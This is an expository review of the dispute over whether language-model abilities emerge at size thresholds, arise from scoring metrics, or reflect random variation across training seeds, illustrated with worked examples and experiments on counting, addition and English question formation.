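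This weakens some of the evidence for thresholds. For example, Berti and colleagues count a jump in French-to-English translation as evidence from a continuous metric, but the metric was BLEU. Schaeffer and colleagues did not simulate BLEURT, which uses a trained model to compare meanings, so their answer doesn't cover every result in Wei and colleagues' appendix.

### Making vision models jump

Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by changing only the metric. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

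Two other kinds of network gave similar results. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when the researchers scored each image separately, but seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a short sequence correctly. Networks that recognised handwritten digits did the same.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying error changes smoothly. Because the researchers chose the rules and cutoffs to produce a jump, the experiments can't show that scoring rules created the jumps in language models.

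### Wei's replies

Wei accepts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argues that they can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. For tasks like this, exact match measures what the user needs. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgements of quality also have thresholds.

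Work on long tasks supports Wei on this point. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of log(0.5) / log(p) steps. This is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish, though it finds that accuracy per step does not stay constant in practice. A gain of less than one percentage point would look trivial on a plot of accuracy per step, but it could determine whether someone can give the model a whole job.

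Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it predicted the jump, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In the LaMDA data, the small models' loss was improving, but Wei and colleagues could not predict from this where accuracy would rise sharply. The post from Windows on Theory makes a related point about reasoning tasks, which often require many correct steps in a row. Researchers may not know how to divide such a task into predictable steps before a model has solved it, so they could forecast the model's loss perfectly and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

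Wei also argues that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't show that all tasks improve smoothly. The main example is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), in which LaMDA had to turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. On this task, even the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. This is a stronger objection than a jump in BLEU, because cross-entropy improves with any increase in the probability of the right answer. But this is one task in one model family, and a kink is a change of slope, so it doesn't show that an ability appeared in one step.

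Some critics attribute the jump to the logarithmic horizontal axis that scaling plots usually have. Wei replotted the arithmetic scores on an ordinary axis and still found a jump between GPT-3 models of about 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others expect the jump to become a smooth slope if researchers train enough models of intermediate size. Wei thinks this may be true, but points out that someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted the rise. He considers this unpredictability more important than whether the curve is literally discontinuous.

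On this last point, the two sides are closer than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues think a researcher with the right metric and enough test data could have predicted the rise. In the rough calculation above, two nonzero scores on three-digit addition were enough to predict the third, but no comparable forecast exists for most of the tasks on Wei's list.

### One loss curve for every run

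Schaeffer and colleagues also allow for abrupt changes that no scoring rule creates. The loss on a task might follow one power law up to a certain model size and a different one after that, or a task might require several skills that only larger models have learned. They think some jumps could have these causes and others could come from the metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. But part of its evidence comes from sudden changes within a single training run, which need not produce jumps between finished models of different sizes.

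The derivation also leaves out chance in training. It assumes one smooth loss curve for each task, so the number of parameters determines the loss, and the loss determines the score. This implies that two models of the same size, trained in the same way from different random seeds, would perform equally well. The tests on GPT-3 and LaMDA couldn't check this, because they used one model at each size. More test problems would have measured each model more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how another training run would have turned out.

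Suppose half the runs at some size reach p = 0.5 and the other half reach p = 0.97. On five-token answers, the runs average an exact-match score of 44 percent and 1.3 wrong tokens per answer, but no single run is close to either average.

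## The case that the odds of success shift gradually

Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random starting conditions. Some copies learned a skill while others didn't, and the share that learned it rose gradually as the models grew. They argue that training runs split this way around a breakthrough.

### The mean as a mixture

Suppose that a training run at scale N succeeds with probability p(N). This is a share of runs, unlike the p of the last section, which was the probability of a single token. If successful runs score s(N) on average and failed runs score f(N), the average over all runs is

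mean score = p(N) × s(N) + (1 − p(N)) × f(N)

The formula is true by arithmetic, however a researcher divides the runs into two groups. The account's substantive claims are about the formula's terms.

The first claim is that the scores are bimodal. If they were spread evenly, p(N) would depend on where the researcher drew the line between success and failure.

It also claims that p(N) and s(N) change gradually with scale. This doesn't follow from the fact that runs fall into two groups. Runs could split cleanly at every size while p(N) jumped from 0.05 to 0.95 between one size and the next, which would leave the threshold view almost intact.

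One abrupt change is still possible. Every run fails below some minimum capacity, and a group of successful runs may appear suddenly when models reach it. Zhao and colleagues place this point well below the scale at which most runs succeed, so the sudden change would happen at a smaller size than the visible jump.

### An illustration with four sizes

The numbers in this example are invented. Successful runs always score 0.9, failed runs always score 0, and only the chance of success changes:

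| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The mean rises in a straight line, but the most common score jumps between sizes 2 and 3. Someone who trains only one model at each size sees neither pattern. Their first success has a 30 percent chance of coming at size 2, a 42 percent chance of coming at size 3 (0.7 × 0.6), and a 25 percent chance of coming at size 4 (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9). In the remaining 3 percent of cases, no model succeeds. Three careful teams using the same recipe could therefore report three different thresholds.

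Some curves also rise and then fall. The chance that the model of size 2 succeeds and the model of size 3 fails is 12 percent, and the chance that size 3 succeeds and size 4 fails is 6 percent. So 18 percent of single-run curves would show an ability disappearing as models grew, although the chance of success never fell.

Averaging a few runs still gives a noisy estimate. With three runs at size 3, the true mean is 0.54, but the average can only be 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. It will be 0 about 6 percent of the time and 0.9 about 22 percent of the time. Runs vary most when the chance of success is near one half, so a researcher who can do only a few extra runs learns most by doing them near the breakthrough.

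The same odds can produce smooth curves if successful runs also score higher as size increases. Suppose they score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at sizes 2, 3 and 4. If all of a researcher's runs succeed, which happens 16 percent of the time, the scores climb steadily. If the runs fail until size 4, the scores jump from 0 to 0.9. This is how Zhao and colleagues can find both smooth and emergent curves in one set of experiments.

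### Why a fixed seed doesn't link the sizes

Luck still affects which runs succeed when every size uses the same seed. The seed only fixes a list of random numbers, which the training program assigns one after another to the network's starting weights. The fifth number goes to the second layer if the first layer is a 2 × 2 grid of weights, but becomes the middle weight of the first layer if that grid is 3 × 3. Adding layers without widening them may leave the lower layers' starting values unchanged, but those layers then train alongside different ones, and a start that worked in the shallower network may not work in the deeper one.

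A researcher can, however, keep the order of the training examples the same for every model size, and that order can also affect the outcome. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders to train 15 models on addition. The models' accuracy on sums longer than any in training varied with the data order even when the initial weights were the same, though some initial weights did well with almost any order. If one order helped models of every size, runs that shared it wouldn't be fully independent, and multiplying their chances as in the illustration would be slightly wrong.

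### Runs that differ only on unfamiliar examples

Researchers had noticed large differences between otherwise identical training runs well before the dispute over emergence. Often the differences appeared only on out-of-distribution tests, whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

In the best-known case, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor",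 where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found similar variation in image recognition, medical imaging and predictions from health records (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on in-distribution tests but behave differently elsewhere. Such a recipe doesn't favour the model the developer wants, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which model it produces.

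This helps to explain how loss can fall smoothly while task scores jump. Pretraining loss measures performance on text like the training text, and a downstream task may be quite different. Loss can therefore be nearly the same in every run even if the runs split sharply into high and low scores on the task.

A wide range of scores does not by itself show that models split into two groups. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) looked for groups among BERT classifiers by blending the weights of two trained models in varying proportions. Some pairs produced blends that performed about as well as the originals, while others produced blends with higher loss, and the models fell into clusters on this test. In the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, one cluster relied on shared words and the other was sensitive to sentence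 structure. The boundary between them was not sharp, since models near it behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed somewhat on in-distribution tests.

Small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks have split more cleanly into successes and failures. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) taught models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the wrong question here, but that shortcut worked for every question in the training data. All 50 seeds were perfect on questions where the shortcut works. On questions where it fails, every run that settled scored either 0 or 100 percent, and the mix of sentences in the training data determined how likely each outcome was. Other runs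 kept swinging between the shortcut and the correct rule, so their final scores could fall anywhere and they fit neither category.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) reported perhaps the sharpest split so far. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, keeping the data order fixed and varying only the initial weights. Every model learned to sort lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers disabled the second attention layer, some models kept their full accuracy and the rest dropped to about zero. The models that depended on both layers also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while the others failed. But on a third task, making up a sum of money from coins, the models were spread more broadly and the type of solution predicted success less well, so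 even simple algorithmic tasks don't always divide models cleanly into two groups.

Published results can hide such splits. Zhou and colleagues' main result is more than 98 percent accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on sums of up to 40 digits, but it comes from the best of ten runs. If only 30 percent of runs succeeded, a set of ten would still include at least one success 97 percent of the time.

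### Width and luck

Most of these experiments compare runs at a single model size, so they support the claim about groups but not the claim that the odds change gradually with scale. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) is an important precursor to the claim about scale.

Edelman and colleagues trained networks on a task like working out which few of many switches control a light bulb, where flipping any one of those few turns the bulb on or off. Knowing only some of the right switches doesn't help predict the light, so a network gets little reward for partial progress. They did about 200,000 training runs, using networks 10 to 100,000 neurons wide and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and could succeed with less data.

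The researchers explain this as a parallel search. Each neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to start in a position from which they can find the right switches quickly. A wider network has more chances to contain such a neuron. As a simplification, if each neuron independently has a chance q of a lucky start, a network with r neurons contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^r

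With q = 0.001, the chance of success is about 10 percent for 100 neurons, 63 percent for 1,000 and almost 100 percent for 10,000. The chance rises gradually with width, with no threshold, but someone who trained one network at each of these three widths would usually see one failure followed by two successes, or two failures followed by one success.

Edelman and colleagues also proved an upper limit on luck. For at least one choice of switches,

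chance of success ≤ 2rT / (τ²C)

Here r is the number of parameters, T is the number of training steps, τ is the size of the errors in the signal that guides each step, and C is the number of possible sets of switches. With 50 switches of which 3 matter, C is 19,600. Doubling either the parameters or the steps doubles the limit. The proof assumes worst-case errors, and a higher limit doesn't show that the actual chance rises. The evidence for a gradual rise therefore comes from the training runs.

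These networks are small, and their task was designed to be hard. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* studied Pythia models, which are closer to the models in dispute, and found that larger ones learned abilities in more of their ten training runs than smaller ones did.

### What repeated runs could settle

The three views lead to different expectations once a researcher trains many models at each size:

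| View | Repeated runs at one scale | Continuous metric | Mean over many seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities appear at a threshold | Nearly all fail below it and nearly all succeed above it | A jump or bend remains | Jumps at the threshold |
| The scoring rule makes the jump | All perform about equally well | The jump becomes a smooth improvement | Steep under exact match, smooth under a continuous metric |
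| The odds shift gradually | Two groups near the breakthrough | The two groups remain | Rises gradually, even where single runs jump |

The entries for the two older views describe their simplest versions, because Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues worked with one model per size. A defender of either view could allow for some luck in training. For example, if runs differed slightly in their error per token, exact match on long answers could magnify the differences until the runs seemed to form two groups. The repeated runs should therefore also be scored with a continuous metric.

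This account differs from the threshold view partly in degree. If the chance of success rose from 1 to 99 percent as models doubled in size, repeated runs would look almost exactly as the threshold view predicts. The two accounts differ in practice only if the range where some runs succeed and others fail covers several of the sizes that researchers train.

Zhao and colleagues agree with the threshold view that a model needs some minimum capacity to succeed. But this minimum is hard to locate, because when every run at a given size fails, success may be either impossible or just rare. If none of 20 runs succeeds, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14 percent, since a 14 percent chance would produce 20 failures about 5 percent of the time.

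On this account, as on that of Schaeffer and colleagues, a sharp curve can hide a gradual change. But here the gradual change is in the distribution of outcomes across training runs, so the difference between a failed model and a successful one is still large and real. Scoring the failed model with a more lenient metric doesn't give it the missing ability.

### From the workshop paper to ICML

The claim first appeared in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), a paper for a December 2024 workshop at NeurIPS. Naomi Saphra had earlier worked on the research on BERT clusters and question-formation models, and Sham Kakade on the switch task. The paper's case study was length generalisation, the ability to solve longer examples than any seen in training.

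In that version, adding layers changed the likelihood that a run would succeed, p(N), and widening the layers improved the average score of the successful runs, s(N).

The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as "Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities", with two new authors, Tian Qin and David Alvarez-Melis, who had worked with Saphra on question formation. This version added evidence from multiple-choice questions and grammar to the evidence from length generalisation. The abstract no longer assigns separate roles to depth and width. It adds that the split holds under continuous loss metrics and that the successful group may appear abruptly at a capacity threshold. The accompanying plain-language summary goes further, describing the switch as not "really sudden at all". That description fits the rising odds of success, but not the possible sudden appearance of the first successful runs.

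## Counting and addition across hundreds of runs

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out whether training runs split into failures and successes, so they needed to repeat the training hundreds of times. To make this practical, they chose two tasks that small models can learn, counting and addition, and trained about 6,000 transformers from scratch. The models saw only short examples in training and then had to solve longer ones.

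In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. Given 5 and 9, it should write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and then stop. The training examples contained at most 30 numbers, and the test required 60.

The addition task looks stranger. The model sees 34 + 28 = 62 as

a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8 > a1 2 a0 6

The labels a0 and a1 are index hints, which mark digits with the same place value. Here a0 marks the tens and a1 the units. The answer is in reverse order, with the 2 before the 6. Training covered numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

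### Why the digits are reversed and labelled

Both tasks come from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), who asked in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* when a transformer will learn a rule that works at every length. They wrote solutions in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer's layers can do. They conjecture that a transformer will probably handle examples longer than those it trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them.

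Counting has such a program. The model looks up the two numbers in the prompt and writes the first one. It then keeps adding one to the last number it wrote until it reaches the second number. None of these steps depends on the list's length, so a model that learns them from lists of 30 should also be able to count through lists of 60.

Addition in its usual form is harder, partly because of carrying. To write the first digit of 2,999 + 4,001, a model must account for the carry from the final 9 + 1, which runs all the way to the front. If the last digit of the second number were 0, the answer would begin with 6 instead of 7. When the model writes the units first, each new digit depends only on two digits and one carry. The digit just written usually shows whether there is a carry. In 34 + 28, the model writes 2 for 4 + 8, and because 2 is smaller than 4, there must be a carry.

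The model also has to find the right two digits, which is hard when each number has 40. Index hints let it search for a label and read the digit that follows, much as in the induction heads task. Zhao and colleagues started the labels at a random point, so even short training sums included labels needed for 40-digit sums.

Experiments support both changes. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models without hints on sums of up to 10 digits, then tested them on 11-digit sums. The models often picked digits next to the ones they should have added. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues kept the hints and compared digit orders on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. Models failed to generalize to these sums with the usual order, but with the reversed order, most runs solved them perfectly once training included numbers of more than 40 digits.

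### Earlier signs of luck

Those experiments had already shown that training runs with the same setup could end differently. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues usually trained 20 models for each experiment and reported the median, which can hide a split between runs. If 9 of the 20 models score 100 percent and the rest score 0, the median is 0 percent, but if 11 score 100 percent, the median is 100 percent.

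For some tasks, though, they also plotted every run. One was parity, in which the model must say whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, and may write down intermediate steps. Some of the models trained on strings of up to 30 digits were perfect at 50 digits. Once the training strings reached 40 digits, every model was perfect at 50. The share of successful runs therefore rose with the maximum length of the training strings, while model size stayed the same.

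Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten addition models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero within 10,000 steps and perfectly solved sums of the lengths they were trained on. On longer sums, their accuracy varied widely. In an error analysis of 100-digit sums, two of ten runs had accuracy near zero, while in the others over 90 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. The two failures look like a separate group, but ten runs are too few to establish that, and a single model's accuracy could also rise and fall considerably during training.

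Their results on model size give less support to Zhao and colleagues. Models with 268 million parameters varied about as much between runs as models with 25 million, and with the best-performing position encoding, the larger models did worse on long sums. However, this comparison used five runs per size and focused on the best one, and the best result would hardly change even if each run's chance of success doubled from 40 to 80 percent.

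### Changing width and depth separately

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 or 250 models at each size. They varied width (the number of values that represent each token) and depth (the number of layers) separately. They changed the width by adding attention heads, each of which handles 64 values.

| | Counting | Reversed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at each size | 250 | 200 |
| Longest training example | 30 numbers | 35 digits |
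| Test length | 60 numbers | 40 digits |
| Heads per layer | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Layers | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Examples per batch | 128 | 64 |
| Context length in tokens | 256 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0 |

The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each step, and it fell gradually during training. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. The researchers kept the width at 512, or eight heads, when they varied the number of layers, and kept six layers when they varied the width of the addition models.

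Each addition model's score is its exact-match accuracy on 64,000 test problems. With that many problems, sampling error in a score is less than half a percentage point, so the large differences between runs are differences between the models. The share of successful runs is less precise. If half of 200 runs succeed, the true chance of success could plausibly be about 7 percentage points higher or lower.

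### A jumping mode and a rising mean

All of the smallest addition models failed on 40-digit sums. At many of the larger sizes, scores clustered near either the bottom or the top of the scale. The successful group grew with model size until it held most of the runs, but some runs failed even at the largest sizes. In counting, the group of failures disappeared in the widest and deepest models.

The most common score on addition stayed near zero as the models grew, then jumped sharply, whether the researchers added heads or layers. The mean rose more gradually over the same sizes. Zhao and colleagues counted runs with accuracy above 20 percent as successes and looked at them separately. Both the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

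This matches the pattern in the invented example with four sizes. The share of successes and the average score of successful runs improved in both series, so depth and width did not have the separate effects they had in the workshop paper.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably get a score close to the most common one, and so will see the same jump. This is true at sizes where nearly all runs fail or nearly all succeed, but single-run curves can differ widely near the jump.

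Separate curves for each seed show this variety. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness, and its accuracy jumped between two neighbouring sizes, while seed 205 had the highest linearity, and its accuracy climbed steadily. Both runs used the same data and training settings. An appendix shows the five most abrupt and five most linear curves for each task, and addition also produced both kinds.

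These examples show that one recipe can produce both smooth and sudden curves, but not how common either kind is, because the researchers picked them from the extremes. Among 200 seeds, a pattern with a 1 percent chance should turn up about twice. Seed 93 isn't special, since sharing a seed doesn't link a run at one size to the run at the next. Its curve is one sequence of draws that happened to contain a large jump.

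### The first successful runs

The averages don't show how the second group forms. Scores could rise together and slowly separate, or a few runs could start to score highly while the rest stay at zero. To distinguish these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues compared all the scores at each size with those at the largest size, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one set would have to move to match the other.

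For two sets of n runs, sort each set from lowest to highest and pair the scores in order. The version of the distance that the researchers used is then

distance = √( (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores in the i-th pair. Suppose that nine of ten runs score 1 at the largest size and the tenth scores 0. If all ten runs score 0 at the smallest size, nine pairs differ by 1, and the distance is √0.9, or about 0.95. If one run succeeds at the next size, eight pairs differ, and the distance falls only to 0.89. If four runs succeed, it falls to 0.71.

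A few lucky runs therefore change the distance very little. A sharp drop means that many runs have improved at once.

For addition, the distance dropped sharply at three layers in one series of models and at two heads per layer in the other. In the histograms, a second group of scores first appeared near the top of the scale rather than gradually separating from the rest. The most common score was still near zero at that point and jumped only at a larger size.

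Zhao and colleagues take the sudden appearance of successful runs as the sign that a model has reached the minimum capacity for the task. This capacity can lie below the size where most runs succeed, because even when a network can hold the solution, training may find it from only a minority of starting points.

The main text and the appendix differ on the depth at which addition models first succeed. According to the main text, two groups of models appear at three layers, but the appendix lists two and four layers as the depths where the split is strongest. If the appendix is right, some two-layer models may already succeed, and the sharp change at three layers would be a rise in the odds of success, not the first appearance of the ability. The appendix also gives two layers as the depth with the strongest split in counting, so the researchers may have mixed up the two tasks. Or the two-layer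 addition models may form two groups, but even the better group scores too low to count as successful.

On any of these readings, the change from two layers to three was abrupt. This is an important exception to the claim that the odds shift gradually, and it happens at a specific size, which fits the threshold view.

### One layer is not enough for counting

The clearest evidence for a threshold comes from counting. Zhao and colleagues trained one-layer models, and every seed failed at length 60 at every width. The same models were nearly perfect at length 30. They had learned to count over the lengths they trained on, so the result can't be explained by a general training failure or by the models not having learned the format.

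With 250 failures in 250 runs at a given width, the true chance of success is unlikely to be above about 1.2 percent, though no proof rules success out. The counting program by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues doesn't settle whether success is possible either. They note that each line of RASP-L needs at most one layer, so the program gives an upper limit on the layers a solution needs but no minimum.

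The share of counting models that succeeded rose from zero with one layer to about 75 percent with two. A researcher who trained one model at each depth would see a jump about three times out of four, and would correctly conclude that the task needs at least two layers.

So minimum capacity isn't always well below the scale where the breakthrough becomes visible. The first successes in addition came at a smaller scale than the jump in the most common score, but as counting models got deeper, both happened at the same depth. Random variation still explains why a quarter of the two-layer models failed, but the jump with depth looks much more like a threshold than a gradual shift in the odds. As the counting models got wider instead, their mean score fell before it recovered.

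This gives the threshold view only limited support because the minimum, as in the induction heads task, is far below the sizes in dispute. But the counting result does show that a threshold and random variation can occur in the same task. Every run below the minimum fails for the same reason, while runs just above it can succeed or fail even when they have the same capacity.

### What counts as a success

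The researchers set the cutoff between failure and success at 20 percent accuracy for addition and 50 percent for counting. The exact cutoff hardly matters when nearly every run scores close to 0 or 100 percent, but it matters more when some runs fall in between.

Suppose that, of 200 runs, 80 score 0, 20 score 0.3 and 100 score 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.2, 60 percent of the runs succeed, and their average score is about 0.84. With a cutoff of 0.5, 50 percent succeed, and their average is 0.95. If the 20 middling runs rose above 0.5 at the next size, a researcher using the lower cutoff would report that successful runs had got better, while one using the higher cutoff would report that success had become more likely. The cutoff can't create the jump in the most common score, but it does affect how much of the improvement is attributed to better scores among successful runs and how much to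 more frequent success.

The test length is a less obvious kind of cutoff. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues fed random sequences of numbers to counting models, using one well-performing model for each training length. The models nearly always started with the right number and added one at each step, but sometimes stopped too early, especially on lists longer than those in training.

This suggests another way two groups could form. Suppose every run learns to count reliably up to some length and then tends to stop, and this length varies smoothly between runs, from 35 to 85. On a test at length 60, about half the runs would get nearly everything right and the other half nearly everything wrong. The histogram would show two groups even though the models differed only by degree.

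A continuous metric might not reveal the problem, because a model that is about to stop gives the next number a very low probability. Testing the same runs at several lengths would be more informative. The share of successes should be much the same at lengths 45, 60 and 75 if there are two distinct kinds of model, but should fall steadily with length if the runs vary smoothly in how far they can count.

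For addition, the gap between the training length (35 digits) and the test length (40 digits) is much smaller. This leaves less room for accuracy to fall gradually with length, but a model that could reliably add numbers of up to 38 digits, and no longer, would still count as a complete failure.

### The sizes in between

Whether a change looks abrupt or gradual also depends on the model sizes that the researchers tried. By a common estimate, a transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding those that represent its vocabulary. Going from one head to two doubles the width and so roughly quadruples the number of parameters. With six layers, the addition models grew from roughly 0.3 million parameters to 1.2 million, and the first successful runs appeared somewhere within that range.

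At intermediate widths, the success rate might change suddenly or climb steadily from zero. Zhao and colleagues fixed each head at 64 values, so they had no widths in between, and width always changed together with the number of heads. One head may be too few because the model is too narrow, or because the task requires the model to look for two things at once. Testing two heads of 32 values each would help distinguish these explanations.

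There is no depth between two layers and three, but researchers could vary the width at both depths. If wide two-layer models succeeded as often as narrow three-layer ones, the sharp change would reflect total size. If two-layer models failed at every width, as the one-layer counting models did, depth would be the likely cause.

The gradual changes are better supported because they extend over several sizes. Still, each addition curve has only seven or eight points, with fairly wide margins of error. That is enough to rule out a jump from almost no successes to almost complete success between two neighbouring sizes, but not to show whether the odds rise at a constant rate or in several smaller jumps.

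### Tuning and the odds of success

The hardest objection to dismiss concerns hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Zhao and colleagues list one set of values for each task and use it at every model size. The main values match those Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had used for six-layer models. That earlier team chose them to make the models fit the training examples, not to maximize the number of runs that succeeded on longer ones.

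Small models are especially hard to tune, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They trained language models of different sizes with hundreds of random hyperparameter combinations. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent for models with 134 million. A setting chosen without much care is therefore much more likely to suit the larger model.

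Poor tuning can hide a regular scaling trend. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 hyperparameter combinations at each size, the smooth relationship between size and loss was not visible. It was unreliable with 16, clear with 64, and accurate with 256. They also estimated that the number of hyperparameters with a real effect on the result near the best setting fell to about one as models grew.

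The addition models in the series of increasing width had between about 0.3 million and 42 million parameters, so many of them fall in the range where tuning matters most. If the fixed learning rate suits the larger models but is far from ideal for the smaller ones, the share of successful runs would rise with size even if the smaller models could have learned the task just as reliably at a better one. The minimum capacity could also be lower than it appears. Every one-layer counting model trained with the same learning rate, so the experiment covers many seeds and widths but not other ways of training.

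The training setup also includes how a model represents positions in a sequence. Zhao and colleagues used rotary embeddings, which encode positions by rotating the numbers that the model compares. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues mostly used learned embeddings, and their models generalised less well to longer examples when they tried rotary ones. A different choice might therefore have produced more successes at every size.

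But the objection doesn't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed at the same size, with the same hyperparameters. A poor learning rate could make failure more likely, but which runs fail must still depend on chance. In addition, Lourie and colleagues compared settings by loss on ordinary text, whereas length generalisation can vary enormously between models whose training loss is almost zero. A search for the lowest training loss would have given no grounds for rejecting the failed addition models of Zhou, Alon and colleagues.

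Those researchers also tested tuning more directly. Among the learning rates they tried, 0.0003 seemed to work best for 100-digit sums. Somewhat stronger weight decay made success slightly more likely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was seriously harmful at a rate of 20 percent and didn't clearly help at 10 percent. Tuning shifted the odds of success, but none of these changes made it reliable, and the large differences between seeds remained.

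The design of the network can also affect whether results form two groups. Transformers include normalisation steps, which keep the values inside the network at a manageable scale. Lourie and colleagues compared models that normalise before each main operation with models that normalise after it. As the models that normalise before each operation grew, their losses gathered into a single peak close to the best value, while the models that normalise afterwards kept another peak at a worse value. These peaks come from different hyperparameter settings, not different seeds, so they are not the same phenomenon as a split across seeds, but they suggest that such a split may depend on how a model is built as well as on the task and the model's size.

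Researchers could test this by searching for the best hyperparameters separately at each size, judging them by accuracy on longer examples, and then training a few hundred new seeds with those settings. This would take little compute, since Lourie and colleagues could train a model with 4 million parameters in under an hour on a single graphics processor. If the share of successes still rose slowly with size, poor tuning of the smaller models would no longer plausibly explain the rise. If nearly every tuned run succeeded above the minimum size and failed below it, the threshold view would describe these tasks better.

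## Whether language models split in the same way

Counting and addition may be unusually sensitive to luck. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, left length generalisation out of a set of tests for comparing network designs because results often change with the random seed and the order of the training examples. The counting and addition models were tiny and each learned a single task, while a model pretrained on ordinary text learns many skills at once. The evidence that language models split into failures and successes is weaker in experiments closer to ordinary pretraining.

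### Two rules for English questions

After studying arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues turned to language, using Qin and colleagues' question-formation task. Two rules for turning a statement into a question fit every training example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't", and the hierarchical rule moves "does".

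The training questions don't favour either rule, but Qin and colleagues traced the preference to a second task in the training data, in which the model copies statements. Some of these statements are centre-embedded, meaning that a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. Others are right-branching, with the extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The model can usually predict the next word of a right-branching sentence from the last few words, but in a centre-embedded sentence it has to keep track of the subject until it reaches the verb, so it benefits from learning how the sentence is built.

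None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the researchers included no centre-embedded statements, but the models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement was centre-embedded. Results varied between runs when the data contained both centre-embedded and right-branching statements. For instance, Qin and colleagues saw two groups of runs when 10 percent of the copied statements were right-branching. Zhao and colleagues used 80 seeds and found a split near the other end of the range, with 10 percent hierarchy-inducing data.

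Some runs kept swinging between the two rules, so the groups are less distinct than this suggests. To identify these runs, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and measured each run's total variation, which is the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that alternates between 30 and 90 percent has a total variation of 0.6. They describe the final accuracies as "clearly bimodal only when we exclude unstable training runs".

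A run could have been stable at 50 percent, and none was, so the two groups don't follow by definition from leaving out the unstable runs. But someone about to train a single model can't rule out an unstable run in advance. The final score of such a run also depends on when training happens to stop.

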